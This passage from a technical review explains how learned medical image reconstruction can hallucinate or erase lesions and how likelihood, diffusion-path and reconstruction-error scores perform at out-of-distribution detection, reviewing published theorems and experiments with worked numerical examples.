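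Correcting an image to fit the data doesn't recover the missing information either. For a linear scanner, the standard correction changes the image by a multiple of Aᵀ(y − Ax), which never has a component in the null space. In the two-pixel example, it adds the same amount to both pixels. An image of (8, 1) becomes (8.5, 1.5), which has the right sum, but the pixels still differ by 7. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion models, where the prior can add details that the data don't support and that persist despite the corrections.

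The null spaces of real scans are very large. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) give the example of a 256 × 256-pixel MRI image at an acceleration factor of 4, which has 65,536 unknown values and 16,384 measurements, leaving a null space of 49,152 dimensions. With a single receiver coil, this space contains every image whose k-space values are zero on the sampled lines. Additional coils shrink it, but a change to the image that alters the measurements by less than the noise is in practice almost as hard to detect as one that doesn't alter them at all.

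### How a posterior becomes overconfident

An image can also be wrong because the prior outweighs a measurement that contains evidence of a lesion. Suppose the training patients had no lesions, so the prior for a lesion's intensity, relative to normal tissue, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The true intensity is 1, and the measurement is 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

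Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.1² = 100 and the measurement 1/0.5² = 4, so

posterior mean = (100 × 0 + 4 × 1)/104 ≈ 0.04,

posterior standard deviation = 1/√104 ≈ 0.10.

The 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.23. The truth lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean, although the measurement was exactly right. If the measurement were repeated with the same noise and the readings averaged 1, it would take more than 600 of them for the interval to include the truth.

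The posterior's width doesn't indicate a problem, because its formula doesn't include the measurement. A reading of 100 would move the mean to about 3.8 and leave the standard deviation at 0.10. The textbook *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) notes that this independence holds for linear measurements with bell-curve priors and noise, but not in general. Suppose instead that 1% of the training patients had lesions, with intensities spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a patient belongs to this group would then be 2% after a reading of 1 and 67% after a reading of 2. The posterior can widen after a surprising measurement, but only if the prior allows for such unusual cases.

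One can also compare the measurement with what the prior predicts. In the original example, the predicted reading is 0 with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51. About 5% of familiar patients would give a reading at least 1 away from 0, so a reading of 1 is only weak evidence that the patient is unfamiliar. If the lesion lay in the null space, it would not affect the reading, and this comparison could not reveal it.

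### Separating measured from invented content

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split an image into a part that the measurements determine and a null-space part that they do not, and defined a hallucination map for each. They used the singular value decomposition of the imaging operator A to rank image patterns by how strongly they affect the measurements. Patterns that affect the measurements too weakly to be recovered reliably from noisy data count as part of the null space.

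The measurement-space map subtracts the image that the data alone support from the corresponding part of the reconstructed image. Anyone with the raw data and a model of the scanner can compute it. The null-space map subtracts the null-space part of the true image from that of the reconstructed image. Because this requires the true image, researchers can use the map on fully sampled scans, but clinicians cannot use it to check the reconstruction for a patient who has not had a full scan.

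In the two-pixel example, the data alone support (5, 5). If the true image is also (5, 5) and a method returns (9, 1), the null-space map is (4, −4), which shows the false lesion. If the true image is instead (9, 1) and the method returns (5, 5), the map is zero, because Bhadra and colleagues set it to zero wherever the reconstructed image has no null-space content. They reason that no prior has added anything there. Their definition therefore omits some missing lesions that count as hallucinations in the broader sense.

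To test the maps, they simulated single-coil MRI at an acceleration factor of 3. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images of children from a study of epilepsy surgery. For comparison, they used total variation, which favours images with few abrupt changes, and a network fitted to each scan without training images.

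They marked the regions of each null-space map with the largest structured errors and measured the structural similarity index (SSIM) there, which is 1 for identical images. The U-Net's median SSIM fell from 0.84 on adults to 0.75 on children, while total variation's rose from 0.71 to 0.73 and the untrained network's from 0.73 to 0.76. The U-Net had lost its advantage over methods that learn nothing from other patients, and some of its images contained distinct false structures that the other methods' images lacked. The children's scans came from different scanners, so it is unclear whether age, surgery or equipment was responsible.

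Ordinary error maps don't distinguish such hallucinations from other faults. Bhadra and colleagues also added phase errors to the simulated measurements, which produced a false structure in the images from all three methods. This structure appeared in the error map but not in the null-space map, because the prior hadn't caused it.

The maps can be hard to use even in research. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* that developers may not have an accurate model of the scanner, that decomposing that model can require too much memory, and that no universal threshold separates hallucinated regions from faithful ones.

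### Accuracy, stability and false details

Gottschling and colleagues asked what happens when a method performs very well on images that the measurements barely distinguish. Let x be an image and d a detail, such as a small tumour, that changes the measurements by at most δ. Suppose that a method Ψ recovers x + d to within δ. Suppose also that it is stable with constant L, which means that a change in the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much. Then for any noise e of size up to δ,

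Ψ(Ax + e) = x + d + z, with ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

The method adds the detail to the image of a patient who doesn't have it. The two patients' measurements differ by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the output for x + d is within δ of the true image. With L = 2, δ = 0.01 and a detail of size 1, the output for x is therefore within 0.05 of the image with the false tumour. The same argument works in reverse, so a stable method that is accurate for the patient without the tumour will erase the tumour from the other patient's image.

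To demonstrate this, the researchers added two drawings to a brain image, a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that clearly changed the measurements. They trained a network to recover the altered image at an acceleration factor of 5. When they gave it measurements of the original image, the network added the Mickey Mouse figure but not the thumb.

A method can avoid this error by being less stable. If two images differ by D, their measurements differ by at most η, and a method recovers both to within η, then its stability constant near those measurements is at least

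(D − 2η)/η.

For D = 1 and η = 0.01, this is 98, so a disturbance of size 0.01 in the measurements can change the image by 0.98. Noise could then determine whether the tumour appears. In an experiment using about 17% of k-space, Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks on measurements with no noise, low noise and high noise. The more noise a network was trained with, the less accurate and more stable it was.

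A further theorem applies to any stable method with small errors on a finite set of images, which may include both the training and test sets. It shows that this set belongs to infinitely many larger collections in which the method hallucinates on every added image. Good test results therefore can't rule out hallucinations. But the proof builds these collections by adding a nearly invisible detail, multiplied by different complex numbers, to one image in the original set. It doesn't show that real patients' images form such a collection. The theorem also states that if the collection is known, an algorithm exists that avoids these errors by using a different network for each set of measurements.

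Gottschling and colleagues also argue that hallucinations caused by noise are not rare events. But for an arbitrary noise distribution, their general theorem guarantees only that the probability of a hallucination is above zero, and it may be tiny. They can make the probability high by choosing bell-curve noise with a suitable small mean, but this result does not specify the variance. None of these results is specific to neural networks. Older methods based on sparsity, the assumption that few coefficients describe an image, generally avoid these problems if the measurements meet certain mathematical conditions and the images really are sparse.

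### Feasible sets and the size of unavoidable errors

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to non-linear scanners and bounded the size of the false details. They assume a set of plausible images and noise smaller than a level ε. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every plausible image that could have produced y with such noise. Its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of these images. The largest diameter over all possible measurements is the worst-case kernel size.

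No method can have a worst-case error below half the kernel size. If the only plausible images in the two-pixel example are (5, 5) and (9, 1), the kernel size is the distance between them, 5.66. A method that returns (7, 3) is wrong by 2.83 for either patient, which is the best possible worst case. But (7, 3) is a blur of the two images and isn't plausible itself. A method that returns only plausible images must return one of the two, so it is wrong by 5.66 for the other patient. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) similarly proves that the lowest achievable average error is between half of an average kernel size and the whole of it.

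Iagaru and colleagues then define false detail transfer. A method transfers a detail d of size η onto an image x if three conditions hold:

- The image with the false detail, x + d, is plausible.
- For every noise pattern in some chosen set, the output for x is within η of x + d and at least η away from x.
- For at least one of those patterns, the method returns exactly x + d.

This can be applied to methods that return several images, in which case all of them must be close to the false one.

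The main theorem concerns methods whose outputs are plausible and consistent (matching the measurements to within the noise). For η up to half the size of d, such a method transfers the detail onto x if and only if it is accurate on x + d, meaning that its error there stays within η for the corresponding noise patterns and is zero for at least one of them. The condition can therefore be tested without knowing the true image of the patient who lacks the detail, by measuring the method's accuracy on a scan that has the detail and then checking whether a plausible scan without it would give nearly the same measurements.

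Three further results limit the size of the details.

- A consistent method can transfer a detail only if it changes the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε.
- A consistent method with plausible outputs can't transfer a detail larger than the worst-case kernel size.
- For any η below half the diameter of a feasible set, some transfer of size η is inevitable if the outputs are plausible and vary too little. This applies to a method whose output hardly changes with noise, and to a consistent method that returns several images differing by no more than η.

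The last result is a general counterpart to the overconfident posterior. If a diffusion model returns twenty nearly identical images for one patient and the feasible set is much wider than their spread, all twenty are wrong for some other patient with the same measurements, even though their agreement may look like certainty. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that training with added noise, a common way to make networks stable, does not prevent this. Reducing the diameter of the feasible set requires better measurements or a narrower set of plausible images.

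### A cyst and a mass in accelerated brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues tested their theory on fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data. They used more than 16,500 brain slices of 320 × 320 pixels, combined the coil data into one image per slice, and simulated an acceleration factor of 8 with 22 fully sampled lines at the centre of k-space. They evaluated a U-Net supplied with the dataset.

They first searched the dataset automatically for two different scans that could have produced the same measurements. The appropriate noise level was unknown, so they took the pairs with the most similar measurements and examined the U-Net's output for each scan. The outputs still showed details that distinguished the two scans, so the measurements differed by more than noise. The search therefore found no usable feasible set, which is unsurprising because the central lines alone contain 7,040 samples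 and two patients are unlikely to match on all of them. The true feasible sets include plausible scans that nobody has taken, so the failed search is weak evidence about them.

The researchers therefore made such pairs by hand. They copied a detail from one scan, kept only the part of the change that lay in the null space, and blended it into a second scan. If the result still looked realistic, it was a plausible true image that would produce almost the same measurements as the second scan.

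One added detail, a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain), still closely resembled the original cyst after the projection onto the null space, and the altered scan looked realistic. When the U-Net was given this scan's measurements, the cyst was missing from its output. The output also lost the changes made by adding or removing blood vessels and by replacing a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. If the altered scans had come from real patients, the network would have returned convincing images without those features.

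By contrast, a mass taken from another scan looked quite different after projection onto the null space, because much of it affected the sampled part of k-space. In its original form, the mass would have changed the measurements, so a method consistent with the measurements of the unaltered scan could not have produced it. It was unclear whether the scan with the distorted remainder of the mass was realistic. If it was, the network had missed an important anomaly there too.

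Iagaru and colleagues took one altered scan whose added detail the network had missed and repeated the reconstruction with ten noisy versions of the measurements. The new outputs differed from the first by at most about 1% of the first output's error, measured as its distance from the true image. This close agreement would have suggested that the reconstruction was reliable, even though it lacked the added detail.

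They also swapped ventricles automatically to create 2,000 pairs and kept 1,686 after removing unsuitable cases. The larger of the network's two errors on a pair was usually above the theoretical minimum, which is half the difference between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. The bound is therefore a useful guide to the size of real errors, at least for this network and the pairs that were kept.

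These tests show that a cyst can be nearly invisible at this acceleration factor, but not how often this happens with real cysts, because the researchers selected the examples and removed the measurable part of each detail before pasting it in. The experiment also simulated only one coil, while clinical scanners use several and so collect more information.

### Hallucinations for familiar and unfamiliar patients

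A hallucination can occur because the prior assigns too little probability to an unfamiliar patient's true image, as in the example with a reading of 1, but it can also occur with a familiar patient and a perfect prior. Suppose that 99% of patients have the image (5, 5), 1% have a lesion and the image (9, 1), and the prior matches these proportions exactly. If the scanner measures only the sum, the most probable image is always (5, 5), so a method that returns it misses every lesion. A method that draws a random image from the posterior would show lesions in about 100 of 10,000 patients, which is the correct number. But on average only one of those lesions would be real. The other 99 would appear in healthy patients, and the method would miss 99 real lesions. More training scans could correct errors caused by a poor prior, but correcting the errors in this example requires more measurements.

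An experiment by Iagaru and colleagues with handwritten digits helps separate the two causes. They trained networks to sharpen blurred, low-resolution digits and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two digits in the dataset had identical low-resolution versions, and the network restored the withheld digits accurately, with no visible hallucinations on 100 test images. With noise, different digits could produce the same measurement, and networks trained at higher noise levels hallucinated more often. Unfamiliarity alone did not cause false digits when the measurements were enough to identify the digit, though a digit is far simpler than a brain scan.

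The sampling procedure can introduce errors even for familiar patients. At each noise level, a diffusion model should account for every clean image that could underlie the current noisy one. This takes too much computation, so common methods use a single average image or a bell curve instead. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compared these shortcuts with a calculation that approaches the exact posterior as the number of training examples grows. The shortcuts made the posterior too narrow or too wide at intermediate steps. Some samples then ended up as images that were likely under the prior but contradicted the measurements, while others fitted the measurements but not the prior. This happened even when the measurements were linear and the posterior had a single peak, as long as the prior had several.

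Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) proved a positive guarantee in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*. Drawing from the posterior recovers images nearly as well as any method could, given somewhat more measurements. One version of the theorem guarantees a small error with 97% probability if the learned prior is close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. This distance is roughly the average amount one would have to change the images of one distribution to obtain the other.

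Such a guarantee can hold for a population and fail for every patient with a rare disease. If one patient in 1,000 has a lesion that changes the image by an amount D, a prior that omits the lesion is wrong by only D/1,000 in this distance. The 97% probability also applies to all patients together rather than to each patient individually. The theorem assumes that each measurement is a random mixture of all the pixels, which makes it unlikely that every measurement misses a particular lesion. An MRI scanner instead collects chosen lines of k-space, and most of a lesion's signal may lie in the lines it skips.

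The theorems on hallucination require a known model of the scanner, and the pasting test requires that model to be linear. The theorems of Iagaru and colleagues also depend on the noise level, on which images count as plausible, and on how one measures the difference between two images. In the brain experiments, they measured this difference only within a chosen region. Several of their results hold only if the method's output is a plausible image. Verifying that is closely related to OOD detection, for which, they note, no general guarantees exist.

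## Experiments with likelihood-based scores on medical images

OOD scores have no general guarantees, so they have to be justified by experiments. Abdi and colleagues tested several likelihood-based scores on six medical collections: blood cells, skin lesions, slides of bowel tissue, kidney cells, and two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for COVID-19. They resized every image to 128 × 128 pixels. For each collection, the near-OOD images came from classes left out of training, which in two-class collections meant the diseased patients. The far-OOD images came from the other five collections.

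### Likelihood below chance

Raw likelihood from the flow model Glow averaged an AUROC of 56.3% on near-OOD images and 35.4% on far-OOD images. When the COVID-19 X-rays were the in-distribution dataset, the far-OOD AUROC was 9.0%.

An AUROC below 50% means that a detector ranks the two groups in the wrong order more often than in the right one. Glow's AUROC of 9.0% means that it assigned a higher likelihood to a random image from another collection than to a random familiar X-ray about 91 times in 100. Reversing the score would raise this result to 91.0%, but it would also lower the near-OOD result on the same X-rays from 65.4% to 34.6%. A hospital can't choose the direction in advance because it doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar image will arrive next.

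An average close to 50% can also hide such reversals. With kidney cells as the familiar collection, Glow's mean far-OOD result across five other collections was 50.0%, but it may have detected some of them well and ranked others backwards. The reversals fit the finding that flows assign higher likelihoods to simple images, but Abdi and colleagues did not measure image complexity, so their data don't establish the cause.

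Another score in the comparison also uses a flow, but measures typicality by the gradient of the log-likelihood instead of its value. In a standard bell curve, the length of this gradient equals the distance from the centre, so a short gradient can expose an image whose density is too high. This score works on a single image, unlike the original typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which needed batches. The score averaged 77.3% on near-OOD and 86.2% on far-OOD images. With skin lesions as the familiar collection, it detected far-OOD images perfectly, while Glow's likelihood reached only 23.7%.

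### Diffusion paths

The highest near-OOD average came from a score based on the path that a diffusion model traces from a scan to pure noise. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, developed the approach on photographs. It uses the gradient of log p at each noise level, which statisticians call the score function (a different thing from a detector's score). If ε denotes this gradient multiplied by −σ_t, where σ_t is the noise level, then two distributions φ and ψ satisfy

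KL(φ‖ψ) = ½ ∫₀ᵀ (g(t)²/σ_t) E_φ‖ε_φ(x_t, t) − ε_ψ(x_t, t)‖² dt,

provided that both end as the same noise. The more the distributions differ, the more their score functions must differ somewhere along the path.

The theorem requires a separate score function for each distribution, but a detector has only one network. Heng and colleagues found that a single network often works well enough on images unlike its training data. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 96.5%. The likelihood bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 9.1% on the same task.

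Abdi and colleagues adapted the method to medical images as follows:

1. The software moves the scan towards pure noise in five steps. At each step the network estimates ε, and this estimate determines the next, noisier image. No random noise enters, so a scan always follows the same path.
2. The software adds up the five estimates. Separately, it adds up their rates of change, which it approximates from the differences between successive steps.
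3. It combines the two sums into one number,

   s(x) = ‖Σ ε_t‖ᵖ + ‖Σ ∂ε_t/∂t‖ᵖ,

   where p = 3 gives extra weight to large values.
4. It flags the scan if this number is improbable under a curve fitted to the scores of familiar scans, whether it is too high or too low.

The second sum is meant to capture the curvature of the path. As the formula is written, though, changes between evenly spaced steps cancel, leaving only the difference between the last estimate and the first, so a bend that later reverses would not affect the sum.

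The same network can serve several collections because the curve defines what is familiar. The pre-trained version scored colour images with a network trained on bowel tissue and greyscale images with one trained on kidney cells. Scoring an image took 55 milliseconds, compared with 940 for a method based on reconstruction error. Each cell in the table gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC.

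| Familiar collection | Glow likelihood | Typicality | Diffusion path, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 33.9% / 45.4% | 55.7% / 91.4% | 89.6% / 95.6% |
| Skin lesions | 53.9% / 23.7% | 70.8% / 100% | 77.3% / 99.1% |
| Bowel tissue | 64.0% / 33.1% | 82.2% / 81.7% | 92.1% / 96.6% |
| Kidney cells | 65.0% / 50.0% | 70.7% / 95.3% | 64.6% / 99.9% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 55.7% / 51.2% | 90.4% / 91.7% | 86.8% / 100% |
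| COVID-19 X-rays | 65.4% / 9.0% | 93.7% / 57.3% | 89.3% / 70.7% |
| Average | 56.3% / 35.4% | 77.3% / 86.2% | 83.3% / 93.7% |

The path score did no better than raw likelihood on unseen classes of kidney cells, and the typicality score beat it on unseen classes in both X-ray collections. Its far-OOD result for the COVID-19 X-rays was only 70.7%, probably because it reused a network trained on kidney cells. A version retrained for each collection averaged 98.3% on far-OOD images, so it must have scored higher than 70.7% on the COVID-19 X-rays. The retrained version did worse on near-OOD images, averaging 77.8%.

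The path score's lead over its strongest competitor, an energy-based model trained with synthetic unfamiliar images, also nearly disappears when the two are compared on the same collections. The competitor has results for only the first four collections in the table, where it averages 79.8% and 97.9%. The path score averages 80.9% and 97.8% on those four, and it does not need synthetic examples.

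Training data changed the results far more. When blood cells were the familiar collection, the near-OOD AUROC was 59.7% for a network trained on ImageNet, 88.6% for one trained on blood cells and 89.6% for one trained on bowel tissue. A network trained on all the colour collections in the benchmark's source reached only 77.5%. On pneumonia X-rays, the ImageNet network scored 45.6% and one trained on combined greyscale collections scored 59.7%, compared with 86.8% for the pre-trained version.

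Abdi and colleagues argue that the theorem remains valid whatever data the network was trained on. In practice, the single-network approximation's results on one set of X-rays varied by 41 percentage points depending on the training data. They suggest that mixing collections reduces the differences between paths, but they didn't test this. They found that a network trained on fewer than 10,000 healthy blood-cell images performed worse than the one trained on about 90,000 images of bowel tissue. A hospital with few scans might therefore do better with a network trained elsewhere, but it would need unfamiliar examples to choose one.

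Reducing the path to one number also hides some differences between images. Heng and colleagues found that their one-number score could not distinguish photographs from their negatives (an AUROC of 50.0%), because the two paths mirror each other and have the same length. Using six numbers that kept the signs raised the AUROC to 99.4%. The score of Abdi and colleagues also discards signs, so it should have trouble with an X-ray whose black and white are swapped. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) takes more information from the network by measuring how strongly its internal features respond to tiny changes in the noisy image. Combining this measure with reconstruction error improved the average AUROC by about six points over the best earlier methods on a benchmark with pairs such as faces and house numbers.

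### Shortcuts in small, curated images

A detector can separate two image collections because their files were prepared differently. Heng and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. Enlarging the small photographs blurred them, while shrinking the larger faces did not, and the detector reached an AUROC of 99.9%. When they blurred both collections equally, the AUROC fell to 50.2%. Abdi and colleagues resized images from different sources to a common size and describe no check for this effect, so part of their far-OOD performance may come from image preparation. The effect is less likely to influence their near-OOD results, because both groups come from the same collection.

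Far-OOD detection can also be too easy to reveal much about a model. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* computed 39 simple measurements, such as roundness and whether the corners are dark, on more than 61,000 images. A small classifier using only these measurements distinguished photographs of the retina from other medical images with an AUROC of 100%. Unlike the detectors above, it was trained on examples of both groups. Even so, a perfect far-OOD score is not evidence that a model has learned anatomy. A failure on such an easy task, like Glow's 9.0%, is more informative.

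Unfamiliar images that are close to the training data (near-OOD) are harder to detect. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that popular detectors worked on some kinds of unfamiliar chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides but failed on near-OOD images.

Small images limit what a near-OOD test can measure. If a chest X-ray covering 40 cm is 128 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 3 mm, and a 5 mm nodule is less than two pixels wide. Good results at this size show that a score can detect diseases that change much of the image, but not whether it would find a small lesion at full resolution. The curators had also sorted the images into classes beforehand. Leaving out one class is a convenient substitute for a rare disease, but it shows little about how the score would handle a hospital's mixture of incomplete scans, implants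 and overlapping conditions. Abdi and colleagues also did not test whether the images their score flagged caused errors in diagnostic software.

### Likelihood of a compressed scan

Graham and colleagues used a transformer to compute the likelihood of compressed codes from whole three-dimensional head CT scans at a resolution of 1 mm. The transformer separated normal head CT scans from each of ten kinds of far-OOD scan, including head MRI, with an AUROC of 100%. There were at most 22 scans of each kind.

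It also detected several alterations of the head scans perfectly, including a missing skull, a changed background and dimmed brightness. For scans with added noise, the AUROC was 49% when the noise was weak and 98% when it was strongest. The altered and normal scans came from the same 47 patients, so differences between hospitals or patients can't explain the separation, as they could if the scans came from separate collections. However, the faults were simulated, and none of the scans tested the response to a new disease. There is some evidence from real faults, as the three least likely scans in the training collection had a misalignment, a missing upper part of the brain and an artefact from patient movement.

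Graham and colleagues then tested whether compression helps. Running a transformer directly on millions of voxels is impractical, so they used small pictures of clothing as familiar images and handwritten digits as unfamiliar ones. A transformer trained directly on the 28 × 28 pixels gave the digits a higher likelihood, which is the usual failure. When they first compressed each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of codes, the clothing correctly received the higher likelihood. They suggest that compression removes texture and other low-level detail that would otherwise dominate the likelihood.

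Compression also affected detection in the head scans. With one fewer compression layer, each scan had about eight times as many codes and detection was much worse. The researchers think the larger number of codes was harder for the transformer to learn.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) corrects the likelihood instead of changing what it measures. It applies likelihood regret to three-dimensional scans and reports that the method performs excellently on large shifts but is only competitive with other methods on very small ones.

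### Likelihood of learned features

An encoder trained on a large image collection can turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on such features and used the probability-flow equation to compute the features' likelihood. For their medical test, they used PatchCamelyon, a collection of small tissue images. They trained the diffusion model on images without tumours and treated images with tumours as unfamiliar.

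The AUROC was 89.4% with UNI, an encoder trained on tissue slides, and 81.5% with another tissue encoder. With DINO, an encoder trained on photographs, it was 61.3%. Even with UNI, a threshold that caught 95% of the tumour images would wrongly flag 45% of the others.

The encoder behind the 81.5% result was trained partly on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive of tumour samples, so tumours may have been familiar to part of the system. Although the diffusion model was trained only on tumour-free tissue, it used features from this encoder. The result is useful for tumour detection, but it doesn't show how the system would respond to a disease absent from both networks' training data.

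Methods can also improve on raw likelihood without pretrained features. Raya (2020), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, trained a VAE on healthy tissue and found its likelihood unreliable. Raya then measured how common an image's values for several model statistics were among familiar images, and detected tumour tissue with an AUROC of 84%.

Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, added a detector to an existing classifier that distinguishes two grades of brain tumour on MRI. They averaged the features from each of the classifier's five stages and trained a normalizing flow on them. Because this leaves the classifier unchanged, a hospital could add such a detector to software that regulators have already approved.

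They also assembled a test set called MedOOD. The familiar scans were T1-weighted brain MRIs of adults with a glioma (a type of brain tumour). They used 274 for training and 155 for testing, including 80 from a hospital that had supplied no training scans. The unfamiliar scans formed 21 groups.

| Unfamiliar scans in MedOOD | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen and lower spine | 100% | 0% |
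| CT and other types of MRI | 94.4% | 22.6% |
| Simulated artefacts and processing errors | 91.0% | 24.4% |
| Children and patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| Other diseases and healthy adults | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Over all scans, the flow reached an AUROC of 84.61%, compared with 80.87% for the best of ten other methods. At 95% sensitivity, it would wrongly flag 105 of the 155 familiar scans (67.74%). The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of groups, since more than a third of the unfamiliar scans had simulated faults, many of which were easy to detect.

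The detector performed close to chance on some of the groups that matter most in practice. The AUROC was 59.0% for patients with a stroke, 60.1% for adults in sub-Saharan Africa and 62.7% for healthy young adults. The African scans were typically of lower quality and showed more advanced disease, which might have made them easier to recognize as unfamiliar, but the detector still mostly failed to distinguish them. It did better on patients with multiple sclerosis, with an AUROC of 84.6%.

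On MedMNIST, a benchmark of 28 × 28-pixel images, the same method detected far-OOD images perfectly and averaged an AUROC of 90.2% on near-OOD images. The training images were abdominal CT slices seen from above, and Lotfi and colleagues counted chest X-rays as near-OOD even though both the body part and the imaging method differ. Only two groups were close to the training data, and the AUROC was 78.2% for abdominal CT seen from the front and 85.8% for abdominal CT seen from the side.

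### Is the likelihood or the representation doing the work?

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood fails on pixels because background and texture dominate it, not because it is inherently flawed. Their strongest evidence is that models that fit the features of familiar images better also detected unfamiliar photographs better. If likelihood were the wrong measure, estimating it more accurately should not have helped so consistently.

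Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain why this defence is doubtful. They argue that re-encoding an image reversibly should not change whether a perfect detector flags it, because no information is lost, but it does change the density. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If the file stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 1/(2x) at brightness x, which is 5 for a dark pixel at 0.1 and about 0.56 for a bright one at 0.9. Re-encoding the same scan has made the dark pixel's density nine times the bright one's.

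They also use a known result that, under weak conditions, a reversible transformation can spread any distribution evenly over a cube. Every image then has the same density, so neither likelihood nor the typicality test can tell images apart. An encoder's features therefore work because the encoder arranges them so that relevant differences change the density. Encoders also discard information, which the theorem doesn't cover. This makes the choice of encoder even more important, since no score can recover a sign of disease that the features omit.

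The experiments mostly support this reply. On the tissue images, replacing UNI with DINO lowered the likelihood score's AUROC by 28 points. Keeping UNI but replacing likelihood with the distance to the nearest familiar images lowered AUROC by only one point. With the other tissue encoder, this simpler distance score was almost four points better than likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues likewise found that features from all five stages of their classifier worked best overall, but the last two stages alone worked better for new diseases and populations.

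Likelihood still has practical advantages once the features are chosen. It needs no disease labels, and Ding and colleagues used the same settings for every encoder, whereas the distance method requires choosing how many neighbours to count. But choosing features means making assumptions about which differences matter, and testing those assumptions requires unfamiliar scans. Lotfi and colleagues trained their flow only on familiar scans but selected the version that best detected another type of MRI. They might have selected a different version if they had used scans of stroke patients instead.

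## Experiments with reconstruction error as a warning sign

Reconstruction error requires no likelihood. It relies on the expectation that a model trained on familiar scans will re-create other familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers train a model on familiar scans, often those of healthy people.
2. The model re-creates the new scan. An autoencoder (a simpler relative of the VAE, with one fixed code per scan) compresses the scan and decodes it. For a GAN, software searches for the input vector whose image best matches the scan. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it.
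3. Software subtracts the re-creation from the scan to produce a map of differences.
4. Software averages the map into one score, or applies a threshold to each pixel to mark a suspicious region.

The last step is usually to clean up the error map. In *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2023), the software smooths the map, strips a thin layer from the brain's outer edge and discards marked regions of fewer than seven voxels. It sets the threshold by trying many values on validation scans with outlined lesions. The complete detector therefore needs annotated lesions, even though the model is trained only on scans without them.

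### Ways to measure the difference

Pixel error compares each pixel x_i with the pixel x̂_i at the same position in the re-creation. The usual forms are the absolute error |x_i − x̂_i| and the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)².

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares features instead. It passes both images through a network trained on photographs and computes ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖² at each location, where φ denotes the network's features. The result depends more on patterns and textures than on exact pixel values.

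*StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging* (Woodland, Wood and colleagues, 2023) used the Wasserstein distance between the brightness values of a scan and its reconstruction. In its simplest form, this distance is calculated by sorting each image's pixels from dark to bright and averaging the differences between the sorted lists. Because the calculation ignores position, a scan with the pixels (0, 0, 9) and a reconstruction with (9, 0, 0) have a Wasserstein distance of zero, although their mean squared error is 54. The measure therefore tolerates small shifts in anatomy, but it can't detect a structure that has only moved.

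### Copied lesions and altered healthy tissue

Reconstruction error can flag healthy tissue or miss disease. According to *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026), models with limited capacity may produce errors spread across normal tissue, making it look suspicious, while more expressive models may reproduce the disease, so the lesion doesn't show up in the error map.

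Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a faint lesion has a brightness of 0.60 where healthy tissue would have 0.50. Elsewhere in the same brain, a sharp healthy edge separates a region of 0.20 from one of 0.80. An autoencoder that compresses the scan strongly replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, as intended, which produces an error of 0.10. But it also blurs the edge to 0.50, which produces a larger error of 0.30 in healthy tissue. Weaker compression shrinks both errors.

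| Compression | Lesion in the re-creation | Error at the lesion | Error at the healthy edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Removed | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Moderate | Half its contrast remains | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weak | Almost completely copied | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Any threshold low enough to flag the lesion also flags the edge. Averaging the error over the image makes the lesion even harder to detect. If the lesion covers 100 pixels and healthy edges cover 5,000, strong compression gives a total error of 10 at the lesion and 1,500 at the edges. A 5% difference in edge error between two healthy patients would be 75, more than seven times the lesion's total error.

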